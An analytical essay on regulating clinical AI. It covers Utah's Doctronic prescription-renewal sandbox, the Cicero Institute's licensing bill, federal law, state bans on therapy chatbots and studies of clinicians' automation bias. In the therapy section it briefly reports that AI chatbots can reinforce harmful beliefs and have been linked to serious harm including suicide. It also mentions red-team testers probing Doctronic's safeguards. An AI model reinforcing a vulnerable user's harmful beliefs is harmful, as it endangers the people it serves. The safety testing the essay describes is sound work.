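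The program is a regulatory sandbox. The state's AI office cannot set one up alone, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, because the agency that regulates the industry has to agree. In this case the agency was Utah's Division of Professional Licensing. It did not give Doctronic a license. It promised not to enforce certain state rules for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. During that time the division will not:

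- treat Doctronic as practicing without a license when its AI authorizes a renewal for a Utah resident;
- discipline a clinician for being the named prescriber on a renewal without having dealt with the patient;
- enforce some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

A licensed person can therefore appear as the prescriber without having made the decision. The waiver does not stop harmed patients from suing, and either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time. Federal law, which Utah cannot waive, also does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. But according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, so the program depends on the agency keeping that position.

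The list of eligible drugs has more than 175 entries, including statins, thyroid pills, antidepressants and birth control. It excludes controlled substances such as opioids. It also excludes lithium, methotrexate and digoxin, which can poison a patient whose dose is only a little too high. But it includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, as well as flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. It also includes a headache pill containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming, which is odd because Doctronic had proposed to focus on drugs with low potential for abuse.

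### How a renewal works

Under the agreement, a renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
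4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests that were due.
5. The AI either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The AI cannot start a drug or change a dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists see a label showing that the renewal came from an AI system. Patients have to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, which varies by drug.

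Human review becomes lighter in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every AI renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every AI renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter |

This order is sensible and resembles a residency, which gradually gives a new doctor more freedom. But while the agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, it does not set how high that rate must be to move to the next stage. The first stage also averages fewer than two patients per drug. If doctors found no serious errors in those 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the statistical rule used earlier for 3,000 cases. If they found none in all 1,250 patients in the first two stages, it could still be about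 one in 400. That may be acceptable for an allergy pill but not for a blood thinner, so it would make more sense for each group of drugs to move through the stages separately.

Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 telehealth urgent-care visits, in which its AI and the clinician gave the same top diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. The study is a reason to run a trial, but it is weak evidence of how the trial will turn out, because the company's chief executive is one of its authors and because diagnosing a new complaint differs from deciding whether a drug the patient already takes is still safe.

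### Results and objections

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported early results after about three months in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. Where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about convenience, help in several languages and more thorough questions.

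The program has moved slowly. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request in November 2026. The original 12-month agreement, signed in October 2025, had ended by then, so the state had presumably extended it. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the service or the state had prolonged the first stage. Either way, nobody yet knows how the AI performs when no one checks a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

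In a letter dated April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the program, which it had learned of only after the launch. Its main medical objection was that "each refill requires reassessment", because a patient's dose may need changing, a side effect may have appeared or the drug may have stopped working. Without that check, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The program continued, and a day later the state sent the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), according to which 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

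Other critics point to medical information the AI cannot obtain for itself. Drug Topics (2026), a magazine for pharmacists, reported the objection that Doctronic's system, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that renewals are relatively low-risk but that an abnormal laboratory result might be a reason to change or stop the drug. The AI asks patients whether they have had the right tests, but some will not know or will misremember.

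Doctronic's best reply is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If the usual alternative is a busy doctor quickly approving the request between appointments, an AI that asks about side effects could be safer. The board's letter describes how a renewal should work, which may not be how most clinics handle it. A patient who cannot get a renewal may also stop taking the drug, which can do more harm than an imperfect check.

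However, the doctor clicking "approve" usually has the patient's chart. Utah considered requiring access to existing health records for the program, and weighed the benefits against how little information clinicians often have when they renew prescriptions (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Records also affect how useful the program's main measure is, because reviewing doctors who see only the patient's photograph and answers can agree with the AI every time and still miss the same abnormal blood test. A better trial would compare the AI's patients with similar patients who renewed through their own clinics, and count the overdue tests, missed doses and hospital visits in each group.

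### The Cicero Institute's model act

Utah's program covers one company and one task. The Cicero Institute, a policy group started by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to create a permanent license for clinical AI in general. Its July 2026 memo, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, argues that an AI that acts like a doctor should be "licensed, insured, and regulated like a doctor", but the bill itself is less like physician regulation than this suggests.

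Under version 2.0, which the Cicero Institute published in August 2026, the license goes to the company. The state would recognize the company as an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", a new kind of health care provider alongside doctors and nurses. The company would have to appoint a licensed physician as medical director if its AI acts on its own decisions, with or without supervision. These rules meet the objection that software cannot be punished.

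Whether a company needs a license depends on the patient's condition and the AI's independence.

| Patient's condition | AI gives information | AI advises | AI acts under supervision | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No license | No license | License only if it orders drugs, tests or devices | License |
| Chronic or not critical | No license | No license | License | License |
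| Critical or time-sensitive | No license | License, unless it only supports a person's own judgment | License | License |

Doctronic's AI would need a license for supervised work in the first stage of Utah's program and a license for independent work by the third. Either license would let an AI prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances. A sepsis alarm would need a license if staff reasonably relied on it as a substitute for their own judgment, but not if they treated it as one piece of evidence. The same software could therefore need a license in one hospital but not in another. The FDA avoids this problem by treating alarms for time-critical conditions as devices regardless of how staff use them.

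The largest gap is in advice to patients. The bill counts an AI as advisory even when it advises the patient directly, as long as the patient decides what to do. A chatbot that recommends a diabetes treatment would need no license, although no clinician would check the advice and chatbots did not help the volunteers in Bean's study choose the right action.

A chatbot also has to work out which row of the grid a patient belongs in. A terrible headache may be a migraine or bleeding in the brain, and the chatbot can tell which is likelier only by asking the right follow-up question. The bill classifies a condition by what was reasonably known at the time, and it protects a licensed company that relied on that classification if the condition later proves more serious. This is fair to a company whose AI asked good questions, but it could also protect one whose AI asked too few, unless a regulator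 argued that the missing facts were reasonably available.

The FDA's discussion paper has much the same four levels of independence, but its second axis is the harm a wrong output could cause. This seems better for drugs. An irregular heartbeat treated with apixaban is a chronic condition, so a renewal would fall in the middle row of the Cicero grid, next to a renewal for hay fever. Yet a mistake with apixaban could cause a stroke or a serious bleed.

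### The two-year provisional license

New companies would normally start with a provisional license for at least two years. The director of the state's licensing division could limit where a company operates, how many patients it takes and which diseases it treats, or require doctors to check a certain number of cases. To get a full license, the company would have to show that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably careful clinician in the same specialty. It could apply to end the provisional period early if the evidence was clear.

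Several clauses weaken these limits. The company could treat people in six "high-need" groups despite any cap on location or numbers, provided it had informed consent and a physician's referral or attestation. The groups include residents of areas short of health professionals, people with several chronic illnesses and people who cannot see a suitable clinician soon enough. These patients have the most to gain from new services, but many are also among the sickest, and a new doctor would not usually start with them. The director could still require doctors to check these cases, which may matter more than a cap on numbers.

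A full license lets the AI do anything that fits its tested specifications and intended use, as long as it meets the standard of care. The company submits those specifications, so it largely proposes the AI's scope of practice. Nurse practitioners can't propose their own scope, because the legislature and the nursing board decide what they may do. Even a full license is limited by testing. If a company tested its AI only on adults with high blood pressure, the license would not let the AI treat children with asthma.

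### The deadline and the two-thirds vote

The state would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and another 90 to decide, with 30 more if it needed a full ethics review. If the director missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional license once it swore under penalty of perjury that it met the requirements on insurance, safety and reporting. That license would last 90 days or until the director decided, whichever came first.

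The Cicero Institute has a good reason for proposing an automatic license, since an agency that never answers can block a product without giving a reason that a court could review. But the clause does not limit the license to supervised AI, so a company could begin treating patients without human review because the agency was short of staff. A fairer remedy would let the company ask a court to order a decision, or limit the automatic license to work that a clinician approves case by case.

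The bill also makes general restrictions hard to adopt. A nine-member advisory board would have to approve, by a two-thirds vote, any rule that materially narrows the scope of licensed AI or makes it harder to enter the market. Rules that widen the scope of AI would not need this vote. The governor would appoint the board's members and could remove them at any time. Four would be clinicians, four would be experts in fields such as AI or health administration, and one would represent the public. A restriction would need six votes, so the clinicians and the public member could not pass one without at least one of the experts. Any four members could block it.

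The director would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. No other licensing board could restrict the use of a licensed AI service, so a medical board with the same concerns as Utah's could only object. The director could still discipline a single company without a board vote, which is the bill's main protection if a product proves dangerous.

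These clauses respond to a real problem, which is that professional boards sometimes use scope rules to keep out competitors. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practicing dentists, had no immunity from antitrust law when it drove non-dentists who offered cheaper teeth whitening out of the market. An AI company could reasonably expect similar treatment from a board of doctors. But a board that no single profession controls would already prevent much of this. The two-thirds rule goes further and favors the companies, since evidence of harm often emerges slowly and the public would bear the risk in the meantime.

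### What has changed between versions

Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, reports that legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 and that neither passed. Much of the change since then is in how the bill is promoted. In January, when it was called the AI Medical Services Act, the Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026) offered investors legal certainty and promised startups a way to avoid waiting years for federal device clearance. The July memo puts patients' safety and access to care first.

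Some changes in wording matter more. The bill before the Iowa Legislature defined advisory AI as a tool whose user would review each suggestion and decide whether and how to act on it "for each patient encounter". In version 2.0, the user is expected only "to determine how to proceed". The newer wording could cover a clinic that decides once to follow a tool's advice and then stops checking it. Under the July memo, the state's medical board would also verify safety data during the provisional period, but version 2.0 gives the final say to the director of the licensing division.

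Version 2.1 followed on September 25, 2026. The clauses Bihorac quotes from it, including the definition of fully autonomous AI and the ban on rules that restrict its scope without a two-thirds vote, are worded the same in version 2.0. Bihorac's summary of the 90-day deadline omits version 2.0's limit on how long an automatic license lasts, which makes the clause sound more generous than it was in August. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators, has posted a draft nearly identical to version 2.0, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for its members to debate.

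### Federal law and the Healthy Technology Act

A state license would not settle whether an AI may prescribe, because federal law lets pharmacists dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it, and Congress wrote that rule with people in mind. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced that January, would let an AI count as such a practitioner if state law authorized it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had cleared, approved or otherwise authorized the AI.

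The bill's strength is that it requires both approvals, so neither a permissive state nor a permissive FDA could authorize an AI prescriber by itself. Very few products would currently qualify. The FDA had authorized no generative AI device by September 2026, so Doctronic's system would not qualify. A company with a "Class A" license under the Cicero bill would not qualify either, because that license is for AI services that do not rely on FDA clearance. A state cannot change a product's status under federal law by calling it a professional service rather than a federal device, as the Cicero Institute does. Under its own terms, the Cicero bill authorizes nothing that federal law expressly prohibits.

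Federal approval may be a weak test, however. A 510(k) clearance does not prove that patients benefit, and the Healthy Technology Act would not require a supervised trial or any human review of prescriptions. Judging by the Associated Press's account, Congress had not changed the law by July 2026. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

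### The American Medical Association's alternative

In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest organization of American doctors, adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. Taken literally, this would not stop the Cicero bill, which licenses a company as a new type of provider without calling anything a physician. Some states already protect professional titles this way. Oregon bars chatbots from using the title "nurse", according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025). These laws prevent deception but do not specify which tasks an AI may perform.

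The AMA's more practical proposal came a month earlier. As Bihorac describes it, the governance framework published on October 13 would let an AI system gain clinical authority through evidence and keep it by performing well. The framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote defines this as permission to work in a defined clinical role, "not licensure to practice medicine". A state following this approach might authorize one system to renew prescriptions for blood pressure drugs and another to read retinal photographs, without making either a provider. A separate AMA brief on liability proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm.

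The AMA's approach and the Cicero bill both require evidence that an AI can do the job, and the Cicero bill also limits an AI to the use it was tested for. They differ mainly on who has to prove what. The AMA's approach gives an AI no authority until someone shows that it can perform a function safely, whereas the Cicero bill presumes that AI services within its scope are allowed unless someone identifies a specific risk backed by data.

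The best argument for the AMA's position is McCoy's "fragile frontier", the idea that an AI that does one task well may fail at the next. Bihorac adds that a physician's license binds a person whom others can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. The best argument for the Cicero bill is that giving AI a role within medicine works only if someone in medicine is there to take responsibility. At a clinic with no doctor, a company with a license, insurance and a legal duty to the patient may be better than a general chatbot with none of these.

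Each side also has something to gain. The AMA has long fought wider scope for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so its caution about AI is partly a defense of doctors' work. Bihorac points out that the Cicero bill's limits on damages, insurance rules and two-thirds vote serve AI companies. On the evidence so far, authorizing one function at a time is the safer way to begin, and it doesn't have to be slow. The state could set the evidence required for each function in advance, give itself a deadline, and penalize the agency rather than patients if the deadline is missed.

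### Tasks that states reserve for people

Some states have decided that people should perform certain tasks, regardless of trial results. Illinois did this for therapy in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy there, though they may use AI for administrative and supplementary work, according to the National Law Review. Therapists may not leave clinical decisions or therapeutic communication to AI, and the state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation, according to *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026).

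By November 2026, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada had banned AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026). California's governor vetoed a bill on AI in psychotherapy, as The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) reports. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts advertising. Texas has a milder rule for medicine in general, under which practitioners may use AI for diagnosis or treatment but must personally review its output before making a clinical decision, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*.

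The case for a ban is strongest in therapy because the conversation is the treatment. A doctor can check a prescription renewal before the patient takes the pill, but reviewing every sentence before a suicidal person reads it would make the conversation unworkable. Aldhalimi notes that AI can reinforce harmful beliefs and that people have linked its use for mental health support to serious harm, including suicide. The case against a ban is that many people have no therapist. In one survey Aldhalimi cites, 13% of 1,058 adolescents and young adults had asked generative AI for mental health advice, and 93% of those found it helpful. This suggests that people will keep asking, though it doesn't show that the advice made them better.

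The details of the Illinois law fit neither argument very well. It leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so a psychologist who uses AI in treatment risks a penalty that a psychiatrist treating the same patient does not. Nevada's law avoids this by including psychiatrists. Illinois also makes no exception for products the FDA has authorized, so a tool with good trial results faces the same restrictions as an untested one. Lawmakers could keep the ban but let the state exempt a tool for a defined use once a trial had shown that it benefited patients.

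A ban on therapy also does little about general chatbots. Aldhalimi observes that when a state regulates only clinicians, patients can leave the clinic and use an unregulated chatbot. Illinois bars licensed counselors from having an AI system talk a patient through a breathing exercise between appointments, but a teenager there can still spend the night discussing depression with a chatbot whose maker has never called it therapy.

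## Whether clinicians can supervise AI advice

Most rules on clinical AI, like the one in Texas, rely on a clinician to review the tool's output before acting on it. The FDA, the European Union and WHO recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI tool's output, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The Cures Act exemption depends on the same safeguard, and even Utah's program for AI renewals began with clinician review.

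Clinician supervision of AI advice, often called having a "human in the loop", protects patients only if clinicians reject bad advice and accept good advice. Experiments suggest they have trouble with both.

### How often clinicians follow bad advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 states. Each read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. On two cases without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Six more cases came with an AI prediction, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had biased to make systematic mistakes. About half of the clinicians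 also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

The standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model cut it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not make up for the loss. On these figures, a tool without explanations would still raise accuracy overall if its advice was biased in fewer than about one case in five.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced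 readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product should be wrong less often than this, but its mistakes may be harder to notice, because a reader who has seen a tool succeed hundreds of times has less reason to check its suggestions.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group got the original recommendations, and the other got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group given the altered recommendations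 scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment.

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. But everyone had access to AI, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Everyone also had the training, which may have helped.

Studies from 2026 found similar weaknesses elsewhere. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot in which the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though on average they trusted those recommendations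 less. Clinicians can evidently doubt advice and still follow it, perhaps because checking it takes effort.

Clinicians may not discover a faulty tool's weak points through daily use, so a hospital can't count on them to do so. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly sorted into high and low sensitivity to a drug. Feedback showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this.

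### How often clinicians reject good advice

Some specialists rely too little on AI. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) generally did better with AI, and automation bias in its purest form occurred only about 7% of the time. But they were reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not it was right. The nurses' pilot cites a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists also relied little on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so a result from one specialty may not apply to another.

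*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measured how often physicians trusted wrong AI answers and distrusted correct ones. Physicians ranked the answers by how much they would rely on them, and the researchers counted a first-place ranking as trust. With GPT-o3, a model that showed its reasoning, the counts imply that physicians trusted 23.9% of the wrong answers and distrusted 4.6% of the correct ones, though the latter figure is based on just five cases.

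When an AI tool is usually right, clinicians have far more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, although excessive trust looks like the bigger problem.

### When review makes a tool worse

Suppose a tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A clinician reviews every answer, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the right ones. The error rate after review is:

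*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

For example, if the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, it makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A clinician who corrects half of those mistakes but overturns 3% of the correct answers would fix 25 errors and add 28.5 new ones, leaving 53.5. The combined error rate would be 5.35%, which is worse than the tool alone.

Review leaves the number of errors unchanged when the clinician corrects as many mistakes as they introduce. This happens when the tool's error rate is *e* = *w*/(*w* + *c*), which here is 0.03/0.53, or about 5.7%. Review reduces errors if the tool is wrong more often than this and adds errors if it is wrong less often. To reduce the errors of a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the clinician would have to correct more than 57% of its mistakes or overturn fewer than 2.6% of its correct answers.

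| Tool's error rate | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 cases | Mistakes added per 1,000 cases | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 24 | 12.4% |
| 10% | 50 | 27 | 7.7% |
| 5% | 25 | 28.5 | 5.35% |
| 2% | 10 | 29.4 | 3.94% |
| 1% | 5 | 29.7 | 3.47% |

However good the tool becomes, the combined error rate cannot fall below 3% unless the clinician overturns fewer correct answers. But the formula counts all mistakes equally, and some do more harm than others. In the 5% example, review still does more good than harm if the average mistake it corrects is at least 1.14 times as harmful as the average mistake it adds. For instance, the benefit of catching a fatal overdose outweighs the harm of ordering a few unnecessary blood tests.

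In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists still read 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the tool's suggestion was wrong. When it was right, they misread 17.7%. These figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that they would be more accurate than the tool alone only if it was wrong more than 28% of the time. The figures for GPT-o3 put that threshold at 5.7%, but this is too low, because distrusting a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one.

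*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Similarly, in Goh, Gallo and colleagues' study of 50 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), access to an LLM did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although the LLM alone scored higher than they did. Wu's physicians, who left out many of the AI's good suggestions, fit the same pattern.

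Ezekiel Emanuel and three others used such evidence in a *JAMA* essay to argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians at a task, adding a physician to correct it is likely to make care worse (reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). Emanuel also co-authored Bergman's licensing proposal. In the pooled experiments, adding a person improved results where people were better than the AI and harmed them where the AI was better. Emanuel and his colleagues predict that autonomous AI could be ready for some, perhaps many, clinical workflows by 2030.

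Wachter, another co-author of the licensing proposal, expects the reverse. Wachter's book *A Giant Leap* argues that physicians aided by AI will give the best care and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class", according to *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Whyte may be right about emergencies, but that doesn't answer the argument about tasks that AI already does better.

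The essay's evidence has limits, which its authors partly acknowledge. Most of it comes from simulated cases, and a few recent studies found that physicians did as well as AI or better, including on cases with atypical features. One author runs a health AI company, and another invests in that company and in OpenAI. The essay cites one trial with real patients, in which people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This supports AI autonomy for a narrow task with a measurable goal, but not for diagnosis in general.

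### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

Using the tool may also make clinicians worse at catching errors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centers. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which they find at least one is a standard measure of quality.

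In late 2021 the centers introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience. With the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no higher than the rate before it was introduced.

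This was an observational study, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. The centers performed 74% more colonoscopies in the later period, mainly because Poland had suspended its national screening program, which freed capacity for other patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. The patients also differed. The result held after adjustment for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. Zhou adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which could strongly affect how many adenomas they found.

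Other details make a general loss of skill less certain. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. Centers with the highest initial rates declined most, which can happen when unusually good results return to normal. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, though these were too rare to support a firm conclusion.

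Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A bad habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but while it lasts, the doctor is a weaker check on the software.

A real decline would also affect measurements of the software's benefit. In 44 randomized trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. If earlier use of the software had made doctors less careful when working without it, part of that gap would come from worse unassisted examinations. Zhou considers this explanation hard to support without knowing which doctors in each trial had already used AI.

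### Price's proposal

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wants regulators to stop treating the clinician as a reliable final check. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), he writes that leaving final responsibility to the physician "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice". Clinicians are short of time and tend to defer to a machine that is usually right, and many trained before medical schools taught anything about AI.

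Clinicians may also be absent. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price gave the example of a tool that can do an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check its answers. Such a tool is of little use in a town without one.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes Price's remedies. While clinicians remain in the loop, hospitals and regulators should give them training, support, and a clear and limited job, such as checking a result's accuracy or explaining it kindly to a patient. In the longer term, the FDA and groups such as the Coalition for Health AI should test tools with minimal clinician oversight, as if they were to be used where medical expertise is scarce. Experts would check random samples of the tools' work after release.

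Price's argument weakens the case for the Cures Act exemption, which depends on whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. Half of Jabbour's clinicians could see explanations, and the biased model still misled them. A better test would measure how often clinicians catch the tool's mistakes. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, also cites evidence from real use, an analysis of problems with AI devices reported to the FDA. Most of the problems were technical, but those involving human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm patients.

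However, testing every tool as though nobody will check its output could keep useful products off the market. Software that misses one tumor in ten may be unsafe alone but valuable to a radiologist who would otherwise miss two in ten. The fairest approach would be to test each tool both alone and with ordinary clinicians, and to count their oversight as a safeguard only to the extent that the test shows it works. Courts would still have to decide who pays when a clinician's review fails to prevent harm.

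### Making review more useful

The most obvious remedy is a better interface, usually one that explains the AI's output, but explanations have done little so far. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers.

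Seeing a model's reasoning may help clinicians more when the reasoning is visibly bad, because a wrong answer is harder to catch when the reasoning behind it is plausible. In the GPT-o3 study, physicians rejected the model's reasoning as circular or invented in 50 cases, and in 49 of those they did not rank its final answer first.

A different interface would make clinicians record their own opinion before they see the tool's. This should reduce automation bias, and clinicians may catch more of the tool's mistakes. But the pathologists' reluctance to change their minds suggests that clinicians who have committed to a view may also reject more of its correct advice. A hospital could send disagreements to a second clinician, which would take more staff time but should prevent some mistaken overrides.

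Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues reviewed 58 articles for *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025) and found many calls to train doctors to detect AI errors, but little concrete guidance on what to teach them. Qazi's result suggests that a general course is not enough. Practice on cases with planted errors might work better, especially if a teacher points out each mistake afterwards, since the physicians in Vinas's study did not learn well from results alone. To preserve doctors' skills, a hospital could switch the tool off on randomly chosen days, much as the Polish centers did. This would also reveal any decline in those skills, but patients on those days would lose whatever benefit the tool brings.

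Random audits do not require one person to stay alert through thousands of routine cases. If experts examined 300 randomly chosen decisions and found 15 errors, the tool's true error rate would probably lie between 3% and 8%. An audit does not protect patients whose cases are not selected, so it suits decisions that a doctor can reverse later, such as when to schedule a routine follow-up. It is a poor substitute for review before an irreversible treatment.

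Hospitals could also limit review to cases where a clinician can add something, such as a physical examination or a fact missing from the record. The tool's uncertainty might help identify these cases. Suppose a tool has a 5% error rate overall and can flag the hardest fifth of its cases. It is wrong in 17% of those and 2% of the rest. If the clinician from the earlier example reviews only the flagged cases, the overall error rate falls to 3.8%, compared with 5% without review and 5.35% if the clinician reviews everything. This works only if the tool can flag the hard cases reliably, because clinicians would not review errors it made with high confidence.

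## Hospital approval, monitoring and renewal

A clinician who checks one answer at a time cannot see whether a tool is getting worse overall. Somebody has to review hundreds of results together. Hospitals are already responsible for doing this with their doctors, and the licensing proposals would extend that responsibility to clinical AI.

### How hospitals approve and review doctors

Hospitals that take part in Medicare must have an organized medical staff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2019), this staff examines each applicant's credentials and makes a recommendation to the governing body, which decides. The hospital also grants privileges, which are permissions to perform particular procedures.

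Every new privilege a hospital grants a doctor starts with a period of closer review. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits hospitals, allows no exemption for experience, reputation or board certification, according to its *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*. Reviewers might watch a procedure, read charts or count infections. After that, the hospital reviews the doctor's results more than once a year, according to StatPearls, a medical reference. The hospital can return a doctor to closer review if it has concerns about their work. If patients are in immediate danger, it can suspend privileges before holding a hearing.

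Privileges also expire. In *Revised EP for Licensed Practitioner Evaluations*, Meldi and Ford (2023) explain that the Joint Commission extended the limit from two years to three, though some states still require renewal every two. At renewal, staff recheck the doctor's license and board certification and collect quality data and colleagues' reviews. This can take six months and costs an estimated $600 to $800 per doctor. Medicare's administrators recommend an appraisal at least every 24 months (Joint Commission, 2024).

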